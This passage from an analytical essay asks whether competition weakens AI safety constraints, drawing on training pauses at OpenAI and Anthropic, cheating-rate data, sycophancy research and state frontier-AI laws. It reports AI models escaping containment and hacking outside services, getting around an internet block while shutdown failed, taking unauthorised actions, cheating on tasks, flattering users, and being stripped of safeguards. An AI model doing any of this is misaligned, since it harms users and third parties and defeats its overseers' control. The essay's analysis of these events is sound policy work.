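| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | An intrusion by its agents, and the hacking ability of a new model |
| Anthropic, announced around the start of September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
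| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until October 1 | A research model got around a block on internet access |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution |

OpenAI's August pause is a good test of a written rule because the company had to follow it at a bad time. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. The company had just determined that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the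 monitored work, so a developer that monitors its models gets about 83% as much of that work done with the same hardware as one that doesn't.

The pause also followed an embarrassing failure. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. A company with no rivals would have had similar reasons to stop and repair its systems. A failure also led to the September pause. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

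These pauses are therefore better evidence that developers respond to accidents than that they will accept a delay to prevent one. The pauses were also short. OpenAI raised its concerns about Astra on August 7. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release, and OpenAI had launched it by September 11. The threshold delayed Astra by weeks and changed the conditions of its release.

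Anthropic's first pause overlapped with this period. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it followed two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing new product features in the meantime. Pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its closest rival is pausing too, so the overlap may have made it easier for both to stop. But each company had its own incident to deal with, and neither pause clearly depended on the other.

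In November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed it to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it harder to explain as a response to a safety failure. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

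Even this delay partly served the company's own interests, since secure weights protect its most valuable property from theft and the public from misuse. Outsiders also can't tell when training would otherwise have started. Still, a company that cared only about speed is unlikely to have announced a voluntary six-week delay in the month it went public, and the simplest race models would not predict one.

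Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both want rivals to slow down too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement might be difficult. Altman also backed Amodei's public call to slow development, which, TechSpot reports, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law because they usually hurt customers. A binding agreement between firms, the remedy that works best in the race models, is therefore legally risky unless a government takes part.

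### Whether safety sells

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety through a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, other companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

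This is a plausible way for a constraint to make up for its competitive disadvantages, since talented researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But the account comes from an interested party and includes no figures. The best public evidence for it is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy. However, a framework is easy to copy while its demanding clauses are far from taking effect, and all three companies have left themselves ways to adjust to their rivals.

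Anthropic, the best-known advocate of caution among the leading developers, has succeeded commercially. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That success alone may not settle whether safety constraints survive competition.

That is weak evidence that caution helped, because there is no less cautious but otherwise identical company to compare Anthropic with. Customers may have bought Claude because it writes good code, and might have bought more of it if it had fewer safeguards. The company also made much of its money after dropping the promise to pause. Success may also have made caution possible, since a rich company can afford safety research and a six-week delay that would ruin a poor one. And Anthropic attracts attention because it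 succeeded, while few people study cautious companies that ran out of money.

Anthropic's success rules out the claim that any company with costly safety practices must quickly fail. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, those losses were small enough, or its other advantages large enough, for it to survive.

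### Strong models that rarely cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios. The results Gray Swan published in December 2026 do not fit the idea that restraint makes models much less useful. If it did, the strongest models should be among the least restrained.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
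|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable are among the most capable models on sale, and both cheated far less often than Grok. Customers who choose the strongest model will often get one that rarely cheats. The cheating rates of the two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a developer's general attitude to safety cannot fully explain how often its models cheat.

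A strong model may cheat less because it can finish the task honestly. In that case, the low rates reflect ability as much as restraint, and cheating could return when the tasks get harder. To separate the two, testers would need to give every model tasks that it can complete only by cheating, and count how often it reports failure.

Developers also have a commercial reason to train agents not to cheat, because an agent that fakes its results hurts the customer who pays for it. We can therefore learn little from the cheating rates about constraints that protect third parties. The agents that hacked Hugging Face came from the same company as the model with the lowest cheating rate. Even at 0.8%, a million similar tasks would include about 8,000 cases of cheating.

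### What users prefer and what they copy

Users also select for certain AI behavior whenever they rate an answer or choose which model to open. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell people what they want to hear. It found that an answer was more likely to be preferred over another if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

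*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with an AI model that tended to take their side. These participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who has no say in which model the user chooses next.

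In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial had seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers.

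In this episode, OpenAI first selected for user approval and then corrected its mistake, much as the domestication argument says breeders can. It noticed the problem because the flattery was blatant and users complained in public. A milder change might have gone unnoticed and kept its high ratings. Competition may have increased OpenAI's wish to please users, but a company without rivals would also want users to return, so the episode does not show that competition caused the problem.

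Copying is easier to observe among open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Descendants usually resembled their parents, but some traits drifted in a consistent direction. Licences changed from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones, often in violation of the original licence. Descendants therefore lost limits that their parents had, which may have included bans on harmful uses. The documents describing models also became shorter.

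People also remove safeguards on purpose. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of language models modified in this way. In a test, 20 modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. The repositories would amount to less than half a percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted, although the two studies covered different periods and kinds of model. The top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads from the repositories Sokhansanj identified.

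These variants show that unconstrained models can attract users and persist, but not that they are displacing the originals. To test that, researchers would have to track downloads of each original and its modified copies over time, and account for differences in ability. Competition between developers also doesn't explain why the variants exist, since the people who make them usually want the refusals gone for their own purposes, such as getting help with crime or writing violent fiction.

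### How much competition changes people

Company decisions are too infrequent to analyze statistically, but experiments can measure how competition affects individuals. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs and assigned 18,123 online participants to them. Using many designs keeps the result from depending on a single game that might happen to encourage immoral behavior.

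Competition made behaviour worse on average, by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of participants would behave honestly without competition, an effect of this size would reduce that share to about 46%. The effect also varied between experimental designs by more than chance would explain. The spread in true effects was about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design, so any one experiment could easily have been misleading.

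The study is a useful check on the idea that competition reliably corrupts people, although an online participant with a few dollars at stake is a poor model of a chief executive racing for a trillion-dollar market. It measures only how people adapt to competition, because nobody promoted or copied the participants who won. If an industry repeatedly promotes managers who cut corners successfully, its conduct could become much worse than the average effect on each manager would suggest.

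### State laws as a floor

The race models suggest requiring every developer to take the same precautions, so that none gains by dropping them. Three American states have begun to do this for the largest developers. The duties below come from two summaries, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
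|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Suppose that publishing a framework and paying for audits costs $10 million a year. If this is voluntary, a careless developer can save $10 million by not doing it. Requiring it of every developer removes that advantage but still burdens smaller companies more, because $10 million is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

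The laws also preserve practices that began as voluntary promises. GovAI notes that the laws in California and New York and the European Union's AI Act built on company frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets such requirements, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. When a rival speeds up, a company can withdraw only the practices that the law doesn't require.

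That legal part is small. California lets developers write their own frameworks and revise them if they publish the change and their reasons. The state's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent that change. None of the three laws sets a general limit on how dangerous a model may be or requires a developer to stop training at a particular threshold. They mostly make it harder to lower safety standards in secret. This could help with agreements between developers, because a company that wants to match its rivals' safeguards must know what they are.

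The laws also leave out many of these agents and harms. According to Lawfare, the California and New York laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They do not cover a small team that removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so it would not include a million purchasing agents that each tell a profitable lie.

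Penalties may be too low to outweigh a large competitive advantage. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company covered. If a future law required a six-week safety delay that cost such a company a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, skipping the delay would save it nearly $6 million. A $1 million fine would not deter a company that cared only about profit, though a lawsuit and bad publicity might.

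Both OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for stronger national rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory requirements on OpenAI's behalf and says the company now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before. This fits the view that developers feel trapped in a race, but large companies may also prefer one national law to many state laws, or hope to influence rules they expect anyway. Amodei proposes mandatory audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Until a law requires every developer to wait, a rival that doesn't can gain two weeks on Anthropic with each such model.
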